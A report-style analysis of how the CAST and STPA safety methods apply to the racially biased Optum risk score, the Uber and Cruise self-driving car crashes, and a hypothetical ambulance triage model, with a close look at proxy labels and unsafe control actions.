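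Walsh and Schulker record the loss as death or injury and the hazard as a failure to enrol high-risk patients. The 2019 study did not measure deaths or injuries caused by the score, so this loss is an inference, though a reasonable one for people with severe diabetes or high blood pressure.

Their safety constraint, that the system must enrol high-risk patients, is less satisfactory. The programme has too few places for all of them, so no hospital could meet it. The constraint also doesn't mention race, so a model that overlooked sick patients of every race equally would violate it just as badly. A more testable constraint would require Black and White patients at the enrolment threshold to be equally ill on average.

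### A stand-in for need as a flaw of control

In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and a proxy label stands in for something harder to measure. In STAMP's terms, a proxy label can give a controller a process model of the wrong thing. Here the controller tracked spending, but the hospital needed it to track illness. Insurance claims record the care people received, so someone who is ill but can't get to a clinic may look healthy.

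The software in the Moscow crash also relied on a proxy, weight on the wheels, but that error became obvious within seconds. When the risk score wrongly leaves a patient out of a care programme, the patient stays ill, and the hospital may never connect the illness to the error.

CAST's second step, modelling the control structure, shows why the hospital might not notice the underestimate. In Walsh and Schulker's diagram, administrators approve or reject the model, and engineers train it on historic claims. The model enrols patients, releases them or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol or release them. Clinical data go back to the model and the doctors. Nobody, including the administrators who approved the model and the engineers who could change it, receives feedback on how well its decisions work in practice.

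Two omissions from the diagram seem important. It includes the engineers but not the commercial relationship between the hospital and the engineers' employer. It also shows nothing above the administrators, whereas Nelson's analysis of the Comair crash went up to the national regulator.

Obermeyer and colleagues report that the industry's own evaluation, a Society of Actuaries comparison of ten widely used algorithms including this one, measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that consulted this comparison would have received reassuring feedback about the algorithm's cost predictions, but no feedback about how well it identified patients' health needs.

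The other is the regulator. After the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to stop using the algorithm, Impact Pro, unless it could show the algorithm was not discriminatory. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that each violation could bring a fine of up to $1,000. The regulators therefore had a control action, but they cited a journal article as their evidence, which suggests they had no routine feedback of their own.

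### Why each controller acted as it did

In the third step, Walsh and Schulker describe each controller's duty, its role in the loss and the reasons for what it did:

| Controller | Duty | Role in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | The model was a black box; they had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
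| Engineers | Create a model for that purpose | Chose the proxy | They had limited awareness of the medical and social context; no better measure was available; they had no feedback from use |
| Model | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | It predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The model assigned patients automatically; they trusted it; they showed a similar bias |

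Only the model's entry is fully documented, because Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its outputs and the objective its developers had set. The entry explains what the model did, but the engineers made the decision behind it. Walsh and Schulker report no interviews, meeting notes or contracts for the people involved, so most of the reasons given for what those people did are inferred from the outcome.

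The administrators may well have found the model opaque, but they didn't need to understand its parameters to learn that it predicted cost. This was the usual approach in the industry, and academic papers described it openly. An investigator would want to know whether anyone at the hospital asked what the score measured and, if so, what the supplier answered.

The evidence contradicts one of the engineers' reasons, that no better measure was available. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients scored at or above the 97th percentile were Black. The share rose to 21.0% with avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its top group accounted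 for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

The manufacturer had the necessary data too. After the researchers contacted it, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An experimental label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Walsh and Schulker themselves later recommend chronic conditions as a label. They could more accurately have written that no single measure captures health perfectly, and that cost was the easiest to obtain.

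The developers may have had limited awareness of the social context, but this is also an inference. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as an example of poor risk perception and says that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their proxy hid it. The model did not use race as an input, which is consistent with that concern, but leaving race out could not help when the label itself reflected unequal access to care. Researchers had known about the lower spending on Black patients for at least two decades, so a medical adviser might have warned the engineers.

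The list of reasons omits money. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the programme existed partly to reduce costs, which makes predicted cost a reasonable label for one of its aims. The patients they studied were covered by risk-based contracts, under which a health system typically gains or loses money depending on what its patients cost. The engineers may therefore have understood the label and chosen it for a customer who wanted to save money. If so, more training in social context would not have changed their decision, and the hospital would first have had to decide which aim took priority.

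### Would doctors have chosen differently?

Walsh and Schulker conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not eliminate the risk, because people may trust an algorithm too much or share its biases. The 2019 study allows a partial test. It compares the patients who actually joined the programme with those whom other rules would have selected:

| How patients are selected | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
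|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment included slightly more Black patients than random selection would have, but the researchers report that the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors therefore did little to correct the score.

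This doesn't prove that the doctors shared the score's bias. The enrolled patients had about as many chronic conditions as randomly chosen patients with similar scores, so the doctors do not seem to have selected the sickest patients of either race. They may have relied on the score, chosen people they expected to cooperate, or been limited by eligibility rules, such as the exclusion of nursing-home residents. An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by asking doctors to choose from the same records with the scores hidden.

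The model and the doctors probably still share some bias, because the model learned from the results of doctors' decisions. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients or refer fewer of them to specialists, those patients cost less, and a model trained on cost gives them lower scores. A doctor who reviews the scores is therefore not an independent check. The training data for the sepsis alarm contained doctors' suspicions in much the same way.

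The enrolment figures also raise doubts about how much the model decided. Only 1.3% of the patients in the sample joined the programme in a given year, although 3% scored above the 97th percentile. So more than half of the patients who were supposedly enrolled automatically did not join that year. Obermeyer and colleagues describe these patients as automatically identified for enrolment, and the score as a screening tool. Walsh and Schulker's diagram shows the model with more authority than it had at this hospital.

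This matters for the fourth step, in which they identify flaws in the control structure. They think the model had too much decision authority, and suggest it could instead recommend patients to a doctor, show the doctor a risk score, highlight risk factors, or audit the doctor's own choices. They add that these alternatives would work only if doctors don't have the same bias.

A recommendation or score based on cost would give even an unbiased doctor a misleading estimate of need. An audit based on cost could be worse, because it might flag a doctor who had correctly enrolled a very ill patient with low bills. Highlighting risk factors is more promising, since a doctor can judge a condition such as uncontrolled diabetes directly. But a busy doctor would need time to review them, and the hospital introduced the score partly because it had many patients to sort through.

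Giving the decision back to doctors can also shift the blame to them. Kroll and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful combination of medicines, and a hospital that then blames the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. A doctor with a misleading score and little time would be in a similar position. The hospital should therefore change the label before it gives the decision back to doctors.

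### Four recommendations and a missing measurement

The other two flaws Walsh and Schulker identify concern information. First, administrators and doctors did not know how the model assigned its scores, though they had medical and social knowledge that could have improved it. Second, administrators, doctors and engineers all lacked feedback on the model's decisions. Walsh and Schulker suggest the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients as a possible measure.

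The final step is an improvement programme with four recommendations:

- include medical experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm
- train the model to predict something other than insurance costs, such as the number of active chronic conditions
- collect and publish the algorithm's decisions, with patients' identities removed
- explore other ways to divide the work between doctors and the model

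CAST requires someone to take responsibility for each change, but the recommendations don't assign anyone. The developer could change the label, but the hospital controls enrolment and holds the health records needed to monitor it. Without an agreement between them, each could reasonably expect the other to do the monitoring.

For the suggested measure, the hospital should count chronic conditions among both enrolled patients and those just below the threshold, since counting only enrolled patients would miss the sick people whom the score left out. It should also report the results by race, because an overall average could hide the disparity.

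The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The new label would probably reduce this error but not remove it. Kroll and colleagues warn that a STAMP analysis itself substitutes proxies for what matters and is valid only within its own framing. A hospital could adopt all four recommendations, equalize the count of chronic conditions, and still overlook patients with undiagnosed illness.

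### What CAST adds to the diagnosis of a bad label

Obermeyer and colleagues had already identified the proxy, explained why it failed, tested alternatives and begun working with the manufacturer on a replacement. They had also shown that doctors corrected little of the disparity. Walsh and Schulker's second recommendation repeats a remedy the manufacturer had tried about six years earlier. Their analysis contains no new data on the model.

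CAST adds questions about how people chose the label and approved the product. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on CAST call the search for one cause "root cause seduction", and warn that fixing symptoms but not the process that produced them leads to the same accident again. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing a predictive algorithm. If Optum corrected only this label, its next product could use another bad proxy, and a hospital could approve it just as easily. Expert review before approval and regular monitoring afterwards would give both organisations a chance to catch the bad proxy.

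CAST also corrects the impression given by the database entry, where an automated classification lists the AI as the main cause of the incident and places the risk after deployment. In the CAST analysis, the engineers choose the label and the administrators approve the model before it scores any patients at the hospital.

A fuller analysis would need answers from those people. Who proposed cost as the label, and did anyone object? Did the hospital ask for evidence that the score tracked illness before buying it? Did doctors notice that their sickest Black patients had surprisingly low scores, and who could they have told? The *Science* study doesn't answer these questions because it was designed to examine an algorithm. Staff at Optum and the hospital could have answered them, and New York's regulators were in a position to ask in 2019.

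## The Uber and Cruise self-driving car crashes

The CAST analysis of the risk score relied on inference to explain why most of the people involved acted as they did. Crashes involving self-driving cars can leave much better evidence, because the car records what its software detected and did, and investigators can question the company's staff and read their messages. Two American crashes are especially well documented, one involving an Uber test car in 2018 and the other a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

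### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any pedestrian crossing. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

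The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph. Its software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and changed the label several times, but never labelled her a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, but discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. It therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or move with the traffic in the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

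A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have given the car enough room to stop. The car was about 243 feet away at that point and needed only about 140 feet to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking so that a false alarm would not cause a violent manoeuvre. The operator received no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and for that situation Uber's design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown instead of the hardest braking allowed. The operator had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for five of the last six seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

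Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A CAST analyst would also ask why looking away seemed safe to the operator. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. On her first loop that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. Experiences like this could easily have taught her that the car didn't need her to watch the road. Uber had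 a camera pointing at her, so it could have discovered the habit before the crash.

### Eight methods applied to the crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared eight methods on the Uber crash to find one that British road-accident investigators could use. CAST was one of the eight, under the name STAMP-CAST.

| Method | What it represents | What it brought out |
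|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Decisions and events at each level of society, linked by arrows | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards to the driver's late reaction |
| Bow-Tie | Threats and defences around one central event | None of the defences against missing the pedestrian worked |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, information and people or equipment | Problems in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information and 5 of 19 people or objects |
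| Fault tree | Combinations of immediate causes | An unsafe crossing place, disabled brakes and a late driver all had to coincide |
| FRAM | Variation in everyday functions | 7 of 13 functions did not work as safe operation required |
| HFACS | Categories of human and organisational failure | One driver had too many tasks, and Uber had not identified risky behaviour |
| STAMP-CAST | A hierarchy of controls | Control flaws at every level |
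| STEP | A timeline for each person or object | The order of events from the garage to the emergency call |

The CAST consists of one diagram and a short commentary. It lists the lack of regulations for testing automated vehicles, a paved central strip that looked like a pedestrian crossing, and training that did not stop operators using their phones. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the failures were mainly in control rather than feedback.

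Stanton and colleagues wrote before the final NTSB report, relying on a short preliminary report and news coverage. Later evidence of two feedback problems weakens this conclusion. The operator received no alert during the one-second pause, and Uber's oversight of its operators was ineffective although it was filming them. The NTSB also contradicts Stanton and colleagues' statements that the road was unlit and that the software identified the pedestrian at its third attempt.

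The analysis also does not explain why each action made sense at the time. The diagram in the RAC Foundation's *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a version of the study for policymakers, lists as one control failure that the police did not detect and arrest the pedestrian, who had taken drugs. This entry is only hindsight unless an investigator first asks whether any officer had seen her.

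Volvo's automatic braking system was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Stanton and colleagues say that Uber's engineers feared erratic driving if the system reacted to false obstacles. According to the NTSB, Volvo and Uber gave two other reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. A control diagram should show the second problem, because two controllers were sending commands to the same brakes. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving, so the conflict could be resolved. An investigator would want to know what the change required and why Uber had not made it earlier.

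Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap, a method based on the work of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. They rated it best on three of four sets of criteria, though it tied with the fault tree on one of those, and it tied with STAMP-CAST on the fourth. The ratings are their own judgments, and one set of criteria consists of Rasmussen's principles of accident causation, which naturally favour a method he devised. For most of the methods, they found little evidence that different analysts would reach the same results. Their CAST analysis was too brief to test the method fairly.

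*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) also starts from Rasmussen's framework. It adds the Swiss Cheese Model, in which an accident happens when gaps in several defences line up, and the Management Oversight and Risk Tree. Appicharla looks for biases that affected decisions throughout the organisations involved. The study is not a CAST, and Appicharla thinks Leveson overemphasises hindsight bias. Looking for biases could help explain why managers underestimated a risk, but for the Volvo brakes, the technical conflict gives engineers something more specific to fix.

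### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. A news report collected by the AI Incident Database put Cruise's settlement with her at $8 million to $12 million.

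*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events in the Cruise crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

Cruise says its car "unavoidably struck" the woman, but Koopman disputes this using Exponent's figures. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The software sent its braking command about half a second later. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

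### A worked example: the wrong kind of collision

Searches found no published CAST analysis of the Cruise crash, and Koopman's analysis does not use the method. The example below was written for this report. It applies CAST's questions to the published facts, without interviews or access to Cruise's records.

The loss is the pedestrian's injury. Cruise's design made the crash worse because the car dragged the pedestrian, so the hazard is that the car moves while a person is underneath it. The safety constraint is that the car must not move after a collision until a person or system has established that nobody is trapped. The unsafe control action is that the driving software commands the car to pull over when a pedestrian is under it.

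The software's process model explains this command. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) summarises three errors that Exponent found:

| What the process model represented | What was true |
|---|---|
| No pedestrian detected under the car | She was trapped under it |
| Something had hit the side of the car | The front of the car had hit her |
| The car was not yet in the outermost lane | It was already there |

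The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and to pull over after a side collision to get a damaged car out of traffic. Its process model wrongly recorded the frontal collision as a side collision, so it pulled over, which would have been suitable if the model had been correct. The airliner's software in the Moscow crash made the same type of mistake.

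An analyst would next look for feedback that could have corrected the error. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's motion, which made a front wheel spin. The software treated this as a problem with the car's movement and stopped the car without representing her as trapped. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

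Engineers could improve the collision classifier, or change the rule so that a wrong classification does less harm. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The car had enough information to apply such a rule. Although it had lost track of the woman, it had braked because it treated the object in front of it as a possible person. Kroll and colleagues describe eliminating a hazard through redesign as STAMP's gold standard. A required wait comes closer to that than a better classifier, which would still be wrong sometimes.

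Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic, influenced Cruise's decision to let the car move without waiting. That seems likely, because a stopped car annoys the public every time, whereas a trapped pedestrian is rare. But only the engineers or their design documents could confirm it.

An STPA would not have required anyone to imagine the combination of events, which Cruise staff described as an "insane hypothetical". An analyst who listed "pull over" as a control action and asked when pulling over would be dangerous could have thought of a person under the car without thinking of the Nissan. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, investigators can also reuse an existing STPA's control structure and unsafe control actions to start a CAST quickly after an incident.

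### Remote staff, management and the regulator

CAST then moves up the control structure. Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona, and its incident response team was in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controlled the company through driving permits.

| Controller | Information | Action | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Saw and heard the collision, and saw the car pulling over | Reported a "minor collision"; apparently did not call emergency services | No published explanation |
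| Incident response team | The remote staff's description | Classed the crash as minor for more than an hour and a half | Poor handover from the contractors |
| Senior managers | Knew about the dragging by the next morning | Did not point it out to the DMV; kept the cars running | Wanted to correct reports that blamed the robotaxi; saw the crash as extremely rare |
| DMV | Says Cruise did not disclose the dragging | Left the permits in place until 24 October | Incomplete information from Cruise |

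The remote staff could not have prevented the car from setting off. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, and by then it was already moving. An investigator should find out whether they could have ordered it to stop.

But they could have passed on what they saw. Other contractors at the scene noticed within an hour that the car had moved after the crash, and found blood and skin on the ground. The first unambiguous internal message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, when the crisis team looked at the remote staff's data. Cruise had a written plan for incidents, but staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". A CAST would examine that plan closely, because a procedure that people can't carry out under pressure provides little control.

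More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and other officials on 3 October. Managers intended to play a full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting the officials to ask questions. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept people from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. The DMV, however, says that the video it saw covered only part of the accident and left out the dragging, according to Luu's *cruise report*, a summary of Quinn Emanuel's findings. Quinn Emanuel did not interview DMV staff, so its report cannot settle the disagreement.

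Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, also omitted the dragging. A paralegal drafted the first report with little supervision, but two senior employees had approved a version of the text that left out the dragging. Cruise included it in its 30-day report on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

These facts point to incentives as well as poor communication. Managers feared bad publicity, and Quinn Emanuel describes an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. A named person should be responsible for telling the regulator, in words and by a fixed deadline, about any movement of the car after a collision, and someone outside the publicity team should check the statement. This would be better than a requirement to "improve communication", which would change neither the fear nor the attitude.

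Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, because a person in the car could have stopped the dragging and might have prevented the first impact. The Uber crash shows that a safety driver alone is not enough. A company also has to keep the driver attentive and needs feedback on whether it is succeeding.

Cruise paid for both reports, Exponent's is heavily redacted, and both exclude safety engineering practices from their scope. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

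### Why the perception software misjudged

CAST's questions are less useful for explaining the perception errors. The NTSB says that Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This explains the missing label, but not why the software classified her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

Exponent also explained that the Cruise software relied on tracking data from just before impact to classify a collision. By then, the robotaxi's own body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors, and the software had already stopped tracking her reliably about a second after the Nissan hit her. But she still appeared in the sensor data, so it remains unclear why the tracker lost her. Engineers could investigate by replaying the recorded data with small changes, for example to her posture, and seeing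 when the tracker fails, much like the perturbation testing of the delivery drone. Investigators using CAST could also ask who chose the training and test data, and whether those data included people falling or lying in the road.

Uber could make its cars safer without fully explaining why the labels changed. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Engineers had written both original rules, so an investigator could find out who chose them and why.

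## How unsafe control actions are identified when behaviour is learned

In the Uber and Cruise crashes, investigators could see what the perception software got wrong but could not fully explain why. Analysts who apply STPA to a learned component have the same difficulty before any accident. They have to work out which outputs would be unsafe and why the component would produce them. An analyst can identify unsafe outputs without looking inside the model, but often can't explain them even after examining it, so these are separate tasks, though published studies often treat them as one.

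In a hypothetical example, an ambulance service uses a model that reads the transcript of each emergency call and ranks the waiting callers by urgency. The next free ambulance goes to the caller at the top, unless a dispatcher changes the order. The loss is death or lasting injury, and the hazard is that someone in immediate danger waits longer than the service's time limit.

One busy night, a woman calls in Portuguese and says that her father is snoring oddly and won't wake up. Snoring or gasping can be a sign of cardiac arrest, but the model ranks the call sixth. A paramedic who knows nothing about machine learning can say that this ranking is unsafe.

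Explaining it is harder. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which engineers could explain fully. Its software mistook noise from the unfolding landing legs for touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers had expected the noise but left it out of the software's requirements. They could therefore trace the loss to a false belief, the signal that caused it and the missing requirement. The ranking model has no written requirements about snoring and no labelled variable for "cardiac arrest" that an engineer could look up.

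### 288 cells for one control action

In *An STPA Primer*, John Thomas breaks an unsafe control action into four elements, which fit into one expression:

(*S*, *T*, *CA*, *C*)

The letters stand for the source (the controller), the type, the control action and the context.

A context is a combination of values, one for each variable the analyst considers. For the ambulance service, suppose there are four call types (cardiac arrest, breathing difficulty, injury and other), three languages, three load levels (quiet, busy and overloaded) and two times of day. The number of contexts is:

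4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72

The analyst then tests the control action "put this call first" against the four types of unsafe control action in each of the 72 contexts, which gives 288 cells. Another control action, such as "remove this call as a duplicate", would need 288 more. Thomas uses only two types, provided and not provided, and covers timing in extra columns, but his tables grow in the same way.

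Thomas merges rows when a variable makes no difference to the hazard, so analysts don't have to fill in every cell separately. His table for failing to open a train's doors has six rows instead of 16. For example, if the train is moving, keeping the doors closed is safe whatever the values of the other variables.

The ambulance table shrinks even more. Cardiac arrest is equally urgent whether the call is in Portuguese or English, day or night, so the analyst can drop language and time, which leaves 12 contexts. When the service is quiet and has an ambulance for everyone, the order of the calls doesn't matter, so the four quiet contexts become one. The table then has nine rows, or 36 cells.

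This saving applies only to deciding which outputs are unsafe. An engineer who wrote a ranking program by hand could check that it never used the caller's language. A trained model may respond to language even if nobody intended it to, so testers still have to cover all 72 contexts. An analyst who doesn't separate deciding which outputs are unsafe from testing the model could easily drop language from the table and never test the model in Portuguese.

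The table can miss unsafe control actions if the values listed for its variables are incomplete or too broad. Thomas points out that a door can be partly open, so "open" and "closed" don't cover every position. Similarly, a list of three languages leaves out a caller who switches between two of them. Adding "other" would complete the list, but it would put Polish and Tamil in the same row, even though the model might handle Polish well and Tamil badly.

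The 72 contexts also leave out the rest of the queue, which matters because a ranking compares callers. If the analyst adds the most urgent other call, with five possible values (the four call types or no other call), the table grows to 360 contexts and 1,440 cells. The larger table includes a conflict that training cannot solve, because with two people in cardiac arrest and one ambulance, either order is dangerous. Thomas's train has a similar problem when there is a fire on board while it is moving, and he suggests looking beyond the door controller for a solution, such as letting passengers escape to another carriage. Similarly, the ambulance service might borrow a vehicle from a neighbouring district.

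Software can generate the table's cells only once it has the variables. The drafting tool built by Tetteh and colleagues would give the control action "put this call first" four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action, but the language model would choose the contexts.

### Why free text has no such table

Suppose the service adds a language model that writes advice to callers while they wait. Each message is a control action. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>200</sup> possible 50-word messages, most of them nonsense, and without a length limit the number is infinite.

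Thomas divides infinite ranges where the hazard changes. A train can move at any speed, but for the doors only "moving" and "stopped" matter. An analyst could try to group messages by meaning in the same way, for example into those that tell the caller to start chest compressions and those that tell the caller to wait. But messages have no clear dividing point like zero speed, so somebody has to judge what each one means. "Wait for the crew, but start compressions if he stops breathing" belongs in both groups. A final group for "anything else" would make the list complete but would contain both harmless and deadly advice.

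The service could restore the table by limiting the model to 12 approved messages. With the original 72 contexts, this gives 12 × 288 = 3,456 cells. That is a large table, but Thomas reports that analysts have used a few rules to fill in tables with hundreds of rows. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent for a similar reason. They argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for such a wide range of tasks.

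The difficulty therefore depends on the model. Rismani and colleagues emphasise in the later version of their PHASE paper that opacity, autonomy and output complexity vary between linear models, reinforcement learning and generative models. The sepsis alarm has a simple output and readable weights. An insulin policy also has a simple output but may be opaque, and an image generator is opaque and has complex outputs.

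### Five approaches to the same call

Analysts have dealt with learned components in five main ways, and some studies combine them:

| Approach | Published examples | Which outputs are unsafe? | Why would the model produce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a sealed controller | Uncrewed aircraft; coding agent | Lists them by type and context | Finds causes outside the model |
| Analyse the people who build it | Image generators; sepsis alarm; insulin pump | Needs a separate list | Finds decisions that could contribute |
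| Open it up into layers | Emergency brake | Needs a separate list | Suggests faults in the network |
| Test what it does | Delivery drone | Shows which ones occur in tests | Finds conditions linked to them |
| Put enforced limits around it | Calendar agent; planned wingman flight | Needs a list precise enough to enforce | Works without an explanation |

**A sealed controller.** The analyst draws the model as one box and applies the four types to its outputs. For the ambulance service, this produces four unsafe control actions:

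- The model does not put a caller in cardiac arrest first when less urgent callers are waiting for the same ambulance.
- It puts a caller with a sprained wrist first while someone in danger is waiting.
- It moves the father to the top only after the last free ambulance has left.
- It puts him first, then moves him down before an ambulance is assigned because his daughter has stopped talking to start compressions.

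To write this list, the analyst needs to know the service and its hazards, but not how the model works. The analyst can also look for causes elsewhere in the control structure. For example, the dispatcher's screen may have shown only the top five calls, so nobody saw the father in sixth place. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that standard STPA needed little adaptation for a coding agent, probably because the paper's main example, a stop command that comes too late, has causes outside the model. The weakness of the list is that it doesn't distinguish mistakes the model makes every night from mistakes it would never make.

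The analyst can examine the people who build the model, as Rismani and colleagues did with image generators. At the ambulance service, the analyst would ask where the training examples came from. The data team may have removed calls handled through an interpreter because their transcripts were incomplete, leaving few calls in Portuguese. Or the developers may have trained the model to reproduce the priorities that call-takers gave to past calls, including calls where the call-taker also missed the significance of snoring.

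Either finding identifies a decision that someone could change. But the analyst needs records or interviews, which a commercial supplier may refuse to provide, and the link to the father's ranking is still a guess. The developers could test it by restoring the missing calls, retraining the model and checking whether he moves up. Even with good data, a model could rank another caller wrongly.

Qi and colleagues looked for faults inside the emergency brake's neural network, and most of the unsafe control actions they list are causes rather than outputs. To include these causes, they divide the "provided" type into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed actions, so the list can contain both a developer's mistake and a missing brake signal.

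In the ambulance model, a layer-by-layer diagram would probably reveal little about the father's call, since no layer is dedicated to recognising cardiac arrest. Dividing the system into modules, as Kou and colleagues did for a self-driving car, is more promising. If separate programs transcribe, translate and rank the call, the analyst can read what passes between them. A translation that reads "he is sleeping" would show that the error arose before the ranking model, but if the translation is correct, the analyst is left with a single opaque component. This approach also requires the most technical access.

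Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a simulated drone by changing the wind and obstacles around it. A tester could similarly replay the father's call with one change at a time: the same words in English, the same call on a quiet night, or "not breathing normally" instead of "snoring". If the English version ranks first and the Portuguese version sixth, the language caused the difference, though the test doesn't show what the model learned about either language.

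The tester needs access to the running model, a set of realistic calls, and paramedics to decide the correct order for each call. The number of calls needed also grows with the number of contexts in the table. As with the drone, showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure, so showing it separately for each of the 72 contexts would take about 21,600 calls. Those tests could still miss a case like the father's if every test call about cardiac arrest used the words "not breathing".

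The service could enforce limits by having ordinary software override the model's ranking. Whenever a call-taker ticks "won't wake up" and "not breathing normally", the software would put the call in a top group, wherever the model ranked it. This would protect the father even if nobody found out why the model ranked him sixth.

The limit works only if the software has a reliable signal to act on. If it searched the same transcript for the word "breathing", it would miss the father for the same reason the model might have. A limit can also cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of output validation that suppresses correct answers, and calls for repeating STPA after adding a controller. If call-takers ticked both boxes whenever they were unsure, half the queue could end up in the top group, and the service would need another way to rank the calls within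 it.

The sealed-controller analysis is the best place to start, because it requires the least access and produces the list that testers and rule-writers need. The service can then add limits for the most dangerous cases while its developers look for causes. Layer diagrams are the easiest to leave out. None of the five approaches reveals what the model represented about the father when it ranked him sixth.

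### What can take the place of the process model

An investigator would ask a human dispatcher what they thought was wrong with the patient. In STPA, this is a question about the dispatcher's process model, which covers the current state of the process, the desired state and the ways the process can change. For a learned component, inputs and training data each supply part of the process model.

The model gets its information about the current state from its inputs, or from its context window if it is a language model. Thomas argues that a controller can act safely only if its process model distinguishes safe contexts from unsafe ones. An analyst can therefore compare the context table with the list of inputs. If the ranking model never receives the number of free ambulances, it can't reliably distinguish a quiet night from an overloaded one, and the analyst has found a flaw without examining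 the model's internals. Receiving the number doesn't guarantee that the model will make this distinction, because a model can fail to use information it receives.

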